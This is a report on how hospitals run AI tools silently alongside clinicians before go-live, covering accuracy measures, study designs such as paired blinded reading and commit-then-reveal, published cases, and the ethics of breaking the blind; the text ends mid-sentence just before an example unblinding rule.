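# Running clinical AI silently alongside staff before go-live: design, analysis and ethics of blinded parallel studies

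## What a blinded parallel run is and why hospitals do one

A blinded parallel run tests a medical AI tool on a hospital's own patients before staff there start using it. The tool runs on live data as patients arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. Once the hospital knows each patient's actual diagnosis or outcome, the study team compares it with the tool's stored answers, and often with the clinicians' answers too. Researchers have run such studies on software that reads scans and pathology slides, on early-warning scores that estimate which inpatients are about to get worse, and on language models that advise on diagnosis.

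The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto conducted a blinded parallel run from August to December 2020. A typical patient was an infant with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that develops when urine does not drain properly. Some of these kidneys recover without treatment and others need surgery, and doctors usually find out which by repeating the ultrasound every three to six months for several years. During the run, the clinical team examined the infant, including by ultrasound, and decided what to do as usual. A separate research team gave the same images to a model and recorded its estimated probability that the kidney was obstructed, without telling the clinical team. Later the researchers looked up whether the clinicians had decided to operate.

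In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) kept clinicians blind to the model's predictions so that these would not influence care. Blinding protects both the child from an untested model and the measurement of the model's accuracy. If a surgeon had seen a score of 95% and operated because of it, the operation would have counted as evidence that the score was right.

A blinded parallel run is usually called a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as synonyms, and people also say silent mode or shadow mode. These terms all mean that an AI system runs on live patient data, in the setting where the hospital intends to use it, while the people giving care cannot see the output.

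A blinded parallel reading has stricter requirements than a silent trial. The clinician and the AI judge the same patients over the same period without seeing each other's answers, and the researchers score both against a reference standard, the best available determination of what was true of the patient. The SickKids study was a silent trial but not a parallel reading, because its reference standard was the clinicians' own decision to operate, which made the clinicians correct by definition. To learn who was right more often, a study team needs an independent reference standard, such as a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of experts. The blinding also has to work in both directions. A language model that is given the admitting doctor's note before it suggests a diagnosis is not blinded, because the note contains the doctor's answer, even if the doctor never sees the model's.

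Some predictions can be checked against what happened to the patient, without anyone having to judge the right answer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted at admission how long a heart patient would stay. The hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions over the first six months of 2024, hidden from clinicians, and then compared them with the actual stays.

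### The basic measures

Suppose a hospital runs a tool silently on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom turn out to have the condition in question. The counts below are invented.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| AI did not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Clinician flagged | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Clinician did not flag | 30 | 855 | 885 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who get a flag. For the AI it is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who get no flag. For the AI it is 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV), which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. For the AI it is 80 of 170, or about 47%. The clinicians have a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 95% and a PPV of 61%.

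The AI found ten more patients than the clinicians but raised 45 more false alarms, so which did better depends on the consequences of a missed case and of a false alarm. The totals also don't show how many patients both found. The AI's 80 patients might include all 70 whom the clinicians found, or as few as 50 of them. A study team therefore has to keep both answers for every patient and pay particular attention to the discordant cases, in which the AI and the clinician disagree.

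PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If an AI with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the condition, it flags 16 of them along with 98 patients without the condition, so its PPV is 14%. In a test set where half the patients have the condition, the same tool would have a PPV of 89%. A buyer therefore learns very little from a PPV in a brochure that doesn't describe the makeup of the test set.

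Most tools return a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a score becomes a flag. A lower cut-off catches more ill patients and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, where a tie counts as half:

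AUROC = P(score with condition > score without) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1.0 means that every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the hospital had kept only the flags and not the scores, the AI would rank the ill patient higher in 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs and tie in 23,400. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.85.

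The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving a set of accurate predicted risks would make them wrong without changing the AUROC. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 60 of every 200 patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk will have the condition. A hospital that plans to send a nurse to every patient with a predicted risk above 20% needs good calibration as well as good ranking.

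### Three stages from development to use

SickKids takes its models through three stages, which Kwong and colleagues call exploratory model development, the silent trial and prospective clinical evaluation. McCradden and others have based a research ethics framework on the same sequence.

Exploratory development uses records of past patients. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) describes this practice at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which builds tools for Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Its staff train a model on old cohorts and then, where they can, test it on more recent patients and on patients from community hospitals. They look at sensitivity and PPV, and also at the burden of using the tool, including alerts per shift, minutes to evaluate each alert, and the consequences of each false positive and false negative.

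Testing a model on old records tends to overstate its performance, though. A laboratory value may appear in the file beside the admission time but have reached the ward six hours later, so a model that depends on it could not have made its prediction at the time. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin et al., 2023), a framework for putting custom models into the electronic health record, describes a related mistake. A team may exclude patients from the development data for reasons nobody could have known at the moment of prediction, such as a final diagnosis that stayed unclear, but the live model will still have to make predictions for such patients.

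In the silent trial, the team connects the model to live data and does not retrain or adjust it during the run. This tests the system around the model as well as the model itself. In *STEP*, a paper on software for running silent trials in pathology, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) ask whether the system can identify eligible patients in real time, get their data, run reliably and return a prediction while it can still affect a decision. Performance can fall sharply on live data, as when the SickKids model's AUROC went from 0.90 on held-out old images to 0.50 on its first live patients. McCradden and colleagues add that the silent period is the time to choose risk thresholds, check data security and look at fairness between local groups of patients. Duke also uses it to finish the screens and workflows, and lets a few clinical leaders look at delayed results to judge whether the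 thresholds make sense.

Prospective clinical evaluation begins when clinicians see the output. Only then can anyone observe whether they understand it, override it, or defer to it when it is wrong, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* that a silent trial can support claims about how a tool behaves locally in real time, but cannot by itself establish how clinicians and the tool will affect each other in routine care. For example, Duke's institute built a tool to identify lower-risk heart attack patients who did not need intensive care. Emergency physicians, who had to enter the data by hand, overwhelmingly ignored it and said that they did not need a "tool to tell them how to do their job". A silent run would not have uncovered this problem, however accurate the predictions.

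Some researchers divide the path into more steps. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six: development, external validation at other sites and times, silent evaluation, a small clinician-facing study, a randomised trial, and surveillance after launch. The silent run still comes after the last test on old data and before any clinician sees a score.

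A hospital still has reason to run a silent trial when it buys a ready-made tool that a regulator has cleared. Cleared tools have seldom been tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that patients would care about, such as death or readmission. A silent trial does not fill that gap, since a prediction that nobody sees cannot change an outcome. But it can show whether the tool works on the hospital's own equipment and patients before the tool can hurt anyone.

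A silent run also lets hospitals reject weak tools before a full trial. Melissa McCradden, the bioethicist who helped run the SickKids programme, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" on the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* page. She argues that rejecting weak tools at this stage means the money and clinical attention a full trial demands can go to tools that at least function in a real clinic.

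### Two meanings of "concurrent"

Radiologists use "concurrent" to mean something other than a silent parallel run, which causes confusion when a hospital reads a vendor's evidence. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is non-binding guidance on computer-assisted detection (software that marks suspicious places on an image). It defines a concurrent read as one in which the radiologist can see the marks at any time while interpreting the scan. In the second-reader, or sequential, design, the radiologist first reads the scan alone and sees the marks immediately afterwards. In both designs the radiologist sees the software's output, and the researchers compare radiologists' performance with and without it. In the FDA's example of concurrent reading, the unaided reading takes place in a separate session. If the same cases are reused, the agency recommends a gap of at least four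 weeks so that readers do not remember them.

In a blinded parallel run, the AI and the radiologist assess the same patients over the same weeks, and neither sees the other's answer. In a concurrent read, the radiologist sees the AI's output while reading the scan. The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. Software that finds exactly the tumours a radiologist would have found anyway will perform well in a parallel run but add nothing in a concurrent read, where a weaker program that finds tumours the radiologist would miss may help a great deal.

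The patients usually differ as well. The FDA accepts that a field test may be impractical when a disease is very rare, and allows makers to use old cases with a larger share of abnormal ones than a clinic would see. It warns that this enrichment will probably change how readers perform. A live run on consecutive patients keeps the real prevalence and so gives a realistic PPV, but it takes longer because a rare disease may produce only a handful of cases a month.

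### How common silent trials are, and who is writing the rules

Campanella and colleagues cite a scoping review (a survey of existing research) that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. To their knowledge, only one of the 75 tested a model that works from routinely stained tissue slides. That was their own study of EAGLE, which predicts whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR. They attribute the scarcity to the infrastructure required, since a pathology trial has to connect the laboratory's information system, the store of very large slide images and enough computing power.

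Seventy-five is probably an undercount, since a review can only find what teams write up, and Duke routinely runs a silent period for any model that passes its retrospective tests. Still, McCradden said in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) that she was surprised to learn that silent evaluations are not common practice.

Published silent trials vary a lot in quality. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Adelaide University's February 2026 news release on the scoping review, quotes the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, as saying that some trials concentrated on AI metrics with no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guideline for silent trials existed at that point, although there were guidelines for the stages before and after. For clinician-facing studies, researchers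 had DECIDE-AI for early evaluations, SPIRIT-AI for randomised trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for randomised trial reports.

CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is trying to fill the gap. McCradden leads the group, which grew out of her work at SickKids from 2019. It set out to learn how people run silent trials now, through the review and interviews; to survey experts and turn their views into practical guidance; and to produce materials for patients, clinicians, developers and decision-makers. CANAIRI prefers the term "translational trial" for a silent trial that covers human factors, law, economics, environmental impact and public acceptance as well as accuracy. That scope is demanding for a hospital that only wants to know whether a purchased tool can read its own scans. Carolyn Semmler, a psychologist and CANAIRI member, defends it by arguing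 that translation will fail if evaluators look at the model's performance and ignore the system around it.

CANAIRI does not appear to have issued finished guidance as of early December 2026. The latest sign of progress is Health AI Partnership's *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*, an undated notice for a talk on a toolkit under construction and "emerging findings" from a Delphi study, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions until their views settle. In October 2026 T-CAIREM, the University of Toronto's centre for AI in medicine, released a free framework for governing hospital AI from procurement to retirement, with defined responsibilities and approval processes. Because the framework is so broad, a team planning a silent trial will still have to settle many of the details itself.

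## Choosing the question and the study design

A study team needs to settle its question before anyone connects the software, because the question determines what the team has to record. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool works on its own patients needs the tool's output and the patients' eventual outcomes. If it wants to know whether the tool is more accurate than its staff, it also needs the clinicians' own judgements on the same patients, written down before anyone sees the tool's output. If it wants to know whether the tool changes what staff do, some staff have to see its output.

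Published silent trials often leave this unsettled. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which covered 75 studies, found that the stated reasons for running a silent trial varied widely. Most papers reported technical measures, and far fewer described checking the outputs against what was true of the clinic's patients.

### Running the tool silently and scoring it against outcomes

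The simplest design, which SickKids used for its kidney model, measures the tool's accuracy and calibration on local patients but not its benefit to them. *AI as an intervention* argues for judging medical AI by its effect on patients and recommends that a silent trial measure a proximal outcome, one that correlates with the outcome the team ultimately cares about. Measuring the effect on patients takes an experiment, ideally a randomised trial.

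The clinicians treating the patients and whoever later determines the outcome must not see the AI's output. The design adds almost no work for staff, which makes it attractive to a busy department.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 London screening sites, on 9,266 cases between November 2023 and February 2024. The software would have recalled (called back for further tests) far more women than the team expected. At the first review, after about two weeks, its recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had set the software's cut-off using mammograms from around 2016, and attributed the difference to several changes since then, including newer X-ray machines.

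The team then raised the cut-off, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at one service, which met the target. At the other it fell only to 10%, still more than five points above the first reader's. The model did not change, but the team had in effect tested two tools, one on 3,678 cases and the other on 5,588. Cancer was also more common in the later period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The team could still work out how the original cut-off would have performed in the remaining weeks, but only because it had stored the AI's scores and not just its flags.

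The most serious weakness of silent scoring is that the recorded outcome depends on who gets tested, and staff decide that without the AI. Kelly and colleagues also ran the software on 115,973 older mammograms from women whom they could follow for 39 months. It detected 54% of all the cancers that appeared in that time, compared with 44% for the first human readers. It detected 91% of the cancers that the screening round itself had found. The live run had three months of follow-up and 73 cancers, all found by the screening staff. If the AI flagged a woman whose cancer the staff had missed, the flag counted as a false alarm.

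A team can add a human comparison to this design with little extra work by taking clinicians' decisions from the record, but a charted decision only approximates a judgement. A doctor may order antibiotics because a senior colleague insisted, or as a precaution against an infection the doctor thinks unlikely. The screening records had this problem too. At four of the five services that supplied the older mammograms, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the second reading was not an independent opinion. The readers had also never marked the suspicious area on the image, so a recall for the wrong spot in the breast counted as a success for the radiologist. Kelly and colleagues could report that the AI marked the actual tumour 55% of the time, but they had no comparable figure for the readers.

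Some tools cannot run unattended because they need a patient's history as well as an image. *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned silent stage for an eye-disease system at a Shanghai hospital, in which two researchers would sit in on consultations and type in the history, leaving the doctors with no extra work. If the system asked something the doctor had not asked the patient, the researcher would enter "no information available". This design puts the tool at a disadvantage when the doctor asks too little, but it also helps the tool, because an experienced doctor has already chosen the questions worth asking. The protocol excluded cases in which a program error prevented any result, although a hospital would want to know how often that happens.

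### Paired blinded reading

Blinded parallel reading, defined earlier, is also called paired blinded reading. Clinicians record an explicit judgement on every patient, so the team can compare each judgement with the AI's output for the same patient, using tests for paired data. This is fairer than comparing clinicians on one group of patients with the AI on another, because both assess the same patients, even in an unusually difficult week. It also shows whether clinicians and the AI miss the same patients.

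Breast screening suits this design because many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram separately and record a verdict. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that included 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm between April 2021 and June 2022. The study added a commercial AI from Lunit as a third reader. The two radiologists could see neither each other's reading nor the AI's. If any of the three readers called the mammogram abnormal, two radiologists discussed it in a consensus meeting and decided whether to recall the woman. Recalled women had more imaging and, if suspicion remained, a biopsy.

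Because every positive reading went forward, the researchers could work out afterwards what would have happened with fewer readers. Only the last row of this table describes what the hospital did.

| Readers | Called abnormal | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists (usual practice) | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
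| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), and the AI by itself found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). Although the AI found about as many cancers as the two radiologists, the paired records show that each caught some the other missed. Of the 269 cancers, 227 were flagged by both the AI and at least one radiologist, 19 only by the AI, and 23 only by radiologists.

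ScreenTrustCAD was only partly silent. The first readings were blind, but the AI affected care because its flags went to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see its score and its marks on the image. The figures in the table imply that the AI was the only reader to flag 1,898 women, of whom the meeting recalled 87 and 19 turned out to have cancer. Under a fully silent protocol, those 19 women would have received a normal result.

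The meeting's decisions about the AI's flags were also biased. In a follow-up analysis of nearly 55,000 of the women, the radiologists recalled 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI, 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist and 57.2% of those flagged by two radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Yet Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reported that recalls that began with the AI had a PPV 85% higher than recalls that began with one radiologist. The meeting probably dismissed some cancers that the AI had found. Dembrower and colleagues suspect this too, and they planned a follow-up to look for cancers that surfaced in women the meeting had not recalled.

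The "AI alone" row could be biased in the other direction. Of its 861 recalls, 774 were of women whom a radiologist had also flagged, and the consensus panel knew this. If the AI were really the only first reader, the panel would have no radiologist's flag to support the AI's and might dismiss many more of the AI's flags, so the row is a poor forecast of AI-only screening. A team could reduce both problems by telling the panel that a reader has flagged the mammogram without saying which one.

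A team that plans a paired study has to choose between keeping the AI completely hidden and following up the patients whom only the AI flagged. Most researchers have avoided the choice by working with old records. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, only two of them prospective, covering about a million screening examinations. In several of the others, researchers simulated replacing the second radiologist with an AI and settled disagreements with whatever the human readers had decided at the time. A cancer that only the AI had noticed could not count as detected in such a simulation unless it came to light later.

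Even ScreenTrustCAD followed up only the women whom a reader had flagged. The other 49,579 had no further tests, so Dembrower and colleagues could compare how many cancers each reader found but could not calculate any reader's sensitivity. They also lacked a second radiologist's reading for 124 examinations and used the AI's reading instead. This made little difference because only 0.2% of the data was missing, but such substitutions should stay rare because they make the AI and the radiologists look more alike.

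Raters should not know which answers came from the AI. That is easy to arrange for yes or no answers but hard for prose, because a chatbot rarely writes like a doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) rewrote the notes of the AI system, AMIE, and of the primary care physicians so that raters could not tell them apart. Reviewers then checked 30 rewritten notes from each source for clinically significant changes. They found none in the physicians' notes, but in the AI's they found new information in one case and altered information in two. Rewriting can therefore introduce errors into only one side's notes, and a team that uses it should run the same check.

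How much extra work the study creates depends on what staff already write down. The Stockholm radiologists recorded their verdicts as usual, and the extra work fell on the consensus meetings, which had 1,898 more mammograms to discuss. On a ward where nobody normally writes down a probability of sepsis, the study has to introduce a form, and filling it in may change clinicians' judgement. Clinicians who know that researchers will score their judgement may also take more care than usual, which makes them look better than they normally are. Others may relax, knowing that another reader is checking. A team can test for both effects by comparing how often staff flag patients during the study with how often they did in the months before.

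### Commit, then reveal

A chatbot produces nothing until somebody asks it a question, so a hospital cannot leave it running in the background. Instead, in a commit-then-reveal study, clinicians make and finalise their decision as usual, and only then ask the AI and read its reply. The team learns how good the tool's answers are to the questions staff really ask, and how often it would have contradicted the clinicians' decisions.

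*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot alongside staff at Singapore General Hospital, in a clinic that sees about 120 patients a day before surgery. PEACH was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 35 of the hospital's protocols in its prompt. Five nurses and five junior doctors decided on each patient's care as usual, consulting the senior doctor when unsure. After finalising a decision, they could paste the patient's details into PEACH and ask, for example, whether the patient needed to see a cardiologist before surgery. If they had consulted the senior doctor, they then noted whether PEACH's advice matched the decision they had made together.

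The staff asked 80 questions, and the researchers later ran each question twice more. PEACH answered 78 of the 80 correctly the first time and gave 232 correct answers out of 240 overall. The eight wrong answers came from five questions. PEACH got one of these questions wrong all three times, dangerously advising a patient to stop the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three. The hospital's protocol gave the three-day rule for the whole drug class but named only another drug, dapagliflozin, as an example. After the team added empagliflozin to the protocol, PEACH got that question right every time, raising its total to 235 out of 240.

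Ke and colleagues report that PEACH's 235 correct answers out of 240 are significantly better than 95% (p = 0.018). This overstates the evidence, because the 240 answers came from asking 80 questions three times each, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent. The team had also fixed a known mistake and then retested on the same questions. After the fix, PEACH was right in all three runs on 76 of the 80 questions, which is exactly 95%.

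PEACH's advice matched the senior doctor's in 53 of the 58 cases that had a senior decision to compare. That result is hard to judge because the senior doctors did not always agree with each other. When two more of them answered the same questions, Cohen's kappa between pairs of seniors ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ke and colleagues also did not score the nurses' and junior doctors' own decisions for accuracy. Because these staff had committed to an answer on every case, the team could have learned with a little more work whether PEACH was more accurate than the staff.

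In a commit-then-reveal study, staff are blinded only for the current patient. A nurse who reads on Monday that empagliflozin should stop three days before surgery will remember it on Tuesday, so the tool will influence the nurse's later "unaided" decisions. To limit this, a team can delay the answers until the end of a shift or of the study, or at least check whether staff decisions drift towards the AI's over time. The study also needs software that locks and time-stamps the first decision. At Singapore General the researchers relied on instructions to staff, and a busy doctor could in principle have asked the AI first and decided afterwards. Staff also chose what to ask, so the 80 questions are not a fair sample of the clinic's decisions and may leave out cases in which a clinician felt sure and was wrong.

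The extra work is moderate. PEACH replied in 10 to 15 seconds, but staff need time to prepare each query and have to leave their own plan out of the note they paste.

Some researchers have clinicians record a judgement, then show them the AI's output and let them change their minds, to measure the AI's influence as well as its accuracy. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China categorised patients' throat disease before anyone had looked at the larynx. They could then revise their answers after seeing an AI's assessment based on the patient's voice. Their overall accuracy rose to 56.8%, still below the AI's own. Accuracy went up when the AI was right and down when the AI was wrong, and the clinicians were not clearly more likely to accept correct advice than incorrect advice. A study that hid the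 AI's output throughout would not have shown this automation bias.

### A hidden-output arm beside an active arm

A hospital that is ready to show the tool to some staff can keep it running silently for the rest. The hospital can then measure how often the tool would have raised an alert in the silent group, and how often clinicians dealt with the problem without seeing one.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the visit record to the language model GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes filling in an important field. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a safety problem, and a red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. From January to April 2025, Penda randomly assigned half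 of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the tool. For the others it ran in shadow mode, logging alerts without showing them. The study compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 who did not. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check on some part of the visit was still red. In the first weeks the rate was 35 to 40%, both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those from whom they were hidden. Penda's reviewers thought the red alerts were mostly sound, so the similar rates meant that clinicians with the tool were largely not acting on them. Penda would not have noticed this without the hidden group as a baseline. It then made the tool faster and coached the clinicians, and the rate fell to 20% among those who saw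 the alerts while staying at 40% among those who did not. Clinicians with the tool also made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

The comparison also helps avoid giving the tool too much credit. In the hidden arm, 45 to 50% of visits started with a red alert and about 40% ended with one, so in some visits the clinician dealt with the problem without any prompt. If Penda had looked only at the arm with the tool, it would have counted such visits as successes for AI Consult.

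Logged alerts are also useful for checking the tool itself. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors without knowing which group a visit belonged to or that an AI was involved. Across both groups, they found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the colours did not help identify errors, which the raters found in 29% of red visits, 33% of yellow and 31% of green.

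Clinicians in the hidden arm do no extra work, and neither they nor the physicians who rate the visits should see the alerts. But they will almost certainly notice that colleagues have a new tool, and may learn from them how to avoid the same mistakes. This risk was real at Penda, where clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, and their share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35%. The share in the hidden arm did not fall, so little of this learning seems to have spread. Randomising whole clinics would have reduced the risk further, but Penda has only 15 clinics and they serve different populations, so the two groups could easily have differed from the start. The researchers also had to exclude 1,166 visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups, mostly at shift changes.

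Hidden alerts can also mislead because they respond to what the clinician typed, which may differ from what the clinician thought or did. At Penda, for example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert whether the nurse never measured them or measured them and forgot to enter them. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. An alert on such a note would have come too late to help, but it still appears in the hidden arm's log as a missed opportunity.

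### Matching the question to the design

| Question | Design | What to hide, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool work on our patients and equipment? | Silent run scored against outcomes | The tool's output, from treating staff and from those who determine the outcome |
| Is the tool more accurate than our clinicians, and do they miss the same patients? | Paired blinded reading | Each side's answer from the other, and the source of each answer from those who score it |
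| Does the tool give good answers to the questions our staff ask? | Commit, then reveal | The tool's answer, from the clinician until the decision is locked |
| Does showing the output change what clinicians do? | Hidden-output arm beside an active arm | The alerts, from the comparison clinicians; the group, from those who rate the care |

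## Approval, consent and when to break the blind

In any of these designs, the hidden tool will sooner or later flag a patient whom the staff appear to have missed. Suppose a hospital is silently testing software that looks for bleeding on head scans, and the software gives a score of 0.97 to a scan that the radiologist has reported as normal. The patient, who hit her head that morning, is about to go home. If the study protocol has no unblinding rule, whoever notices the score has to decide on the spot whether to break the blind.

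### The argument for telling the care team

Ethicists have debated a similar problem in genetics. Researchers who sequence a volunteer's genome to study kidney disease may come across a variant that signals a different illness. Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, base the duty to report it on a duty of easy rescue. They argue that someone ought to help if the burden is reasonably bearable and the expected benefit to others is large by comparison. The expected benefit depends on both how much good the help would do and how likely it is to work. The duty also covers people who play only a small part in the rescue. For example, a witness to a hit-and-run has to call an ambulance, even though the paramedics will do the rescuing.

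The research team in the head-scan example is in much the same position as the witness. A phone call takes a few minutes and could save the patient's life.

Koplin and colleagues go further and argue that researchers who must report findings they come across by chance must sometimes also look for them. They concede that this duty may not yet apply in genomics, because searching takes extra analysis and genetic counselling. In a silent trial, the software has already done the analysis, and a clinician only has to check the flag. A team therefore can't avoid this possible duty simply by sealing the scores until the study ends.

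Withholding serious findings may also damage trust. *Incidental Findings in Study Participants* notes that researchers who do so may appear to be using people as a means to an end. That worry is greater in a silent trial, where most patients never agreed to take part. Time also matters more than it does with a genetic variant, because a bleed may kill the patient overnight. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, raise the same issue for psychiatric studies that collect data continuously, and ask when researchers must monitor the data and step in.

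### The argument against

The analogy with genetics is weakest on how reliable the finding is. A laboratory can usually confirm that a patient carries a variant, even if nobody is sure what the variant means, whereas an AI flag comes from software whose accuracy researchers are still measuring. Koplin and colleagues accept that researchers should neither report nor look for variants without enough evidence that they cause disease. They give the example of a woman who has her ovaries removed because of a variant that geneticists later reclassify as harmless.

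The first silent run at SickKids shows the harm that reporting every flag could do. Kwong and colleagues report that the model, at the cut-off the team had chosen, flagged all 523 kidneys. Only 136 turned out to need surgery, so the other 387 flags were false alarms. Clinicians might have responded to these with a diuretic renogram, a test that exposes an infant to a radioactive tracer and may involve a urinary catheter. The corrected model did better in a second silent run, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. But only 75 of the 711 kidneys in that run were obstructed, so about four in five of its flags were still false.

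A flag is also less likely to be right if the clinician disagrees with it. In the invented example of 1,000 patients from the start of the report, 47% of the AI's flags were correct. If the AI and the clinicians make their mistakes independently, the AI would be alone in flagging about 24 patients with the condition and 86 without it, so 22% of those flags would be correct. If the two tend to miss the same patients, the figure could fall to around 10%. In the Stockholm breast-screening study, the hospital found cancer in only 1% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged.

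Finding an abnormality doesn't always help the patient, either. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, give the example of computer-aided cancer screening, which reliably finds abnormalities, many of them benign, and can leave patients with anxiety and low-value tests. In their view, a model helps patients only as part of a set of knowledge and procedures that tells staff how to use it. Those procedures don't exist yet during a silent trial, so a ward doctor who is told that the AI gave a score of 0.97 has no way to interpret it.

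Disclosure can also destroy the evidence the study is meant to produce. Every disclosure lets a prediction influence care, and with enough of them the hospital is running an uncontrolled trial of an untested tool. Later patients bear the consequences, because the hospital will have worse information when it decides whether to use the tool.

### Which objections survive

How much evidence is lost by breaking the blind depends heavily on what the tool does. If the software looks for a bleed that is already present, the comparison is complete once the radiologist has signed the report and the server has stored the score, so telling the ward afterwards changes neither result. It may even improve the study, because patients flagged only by the AI would otherwise go home without the further test that could show whether the AI or the radiologist was right. The Stockholm researchers found their 19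 extra cancers this way.

A tool that predicts sepsis in the next six hours is different, because the study loses evidence each time a warning is disclosed. If the ward gives antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a correct prediction will look like a false alarm. Koplin and colleagues suggest that an institution can reasonably bear a burden that does not seriously jeopardise its main purpose, such as producing generalisable medical knowledge. Ten disclosures among 5,000 patients would meet that standard in most studies, but reporting every flag would not.

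The objection that nobody knows whether the model works is much weaker if a doctor checks the patient's data before anyone calls the ward, because the flag then only prompts a second look and the ward hears a colleague's opinion about a scan. But the check takes time from other patients, and a reviewer who knows that the software flagged the scan may be too ready to see an abnormality.

It is therefore defensible to disclose a few urgent findings that have been checked, but not raw flags. *A Just Standard*, on incidental findings in brain imaging research, describes a similar scheme by Susan Wolf and colleagues. Under this scheme, researchers ought to disclose findings with a strong net benefit, such as a brain tumour. They may disclose those with a possible net benefit, such as a serious but untreatable condition that the participant would probably want to know about. They should not offer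 those whose importance is slight or impossible to determine. A hospital has less freedom over the middle group than a brain-imaging laboratory. Once one of its own doctors confirms that a report was wrong, the hospital has found an error in a patient's care and should correct it through its usual procedure, even if the error is not urgent.

### A workable unblinding rule

The team should write the rule into the protocol before the first patient enters the study. The trial-protocol checklist reproduced in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) includes the circumstances in which researchers may unblind and the procedure for doing it. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues more generally that ethical guidance becomes enforceable only when a protocol fixes thresholds and actions in advance. A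 rule for the head-scan study could look like this:

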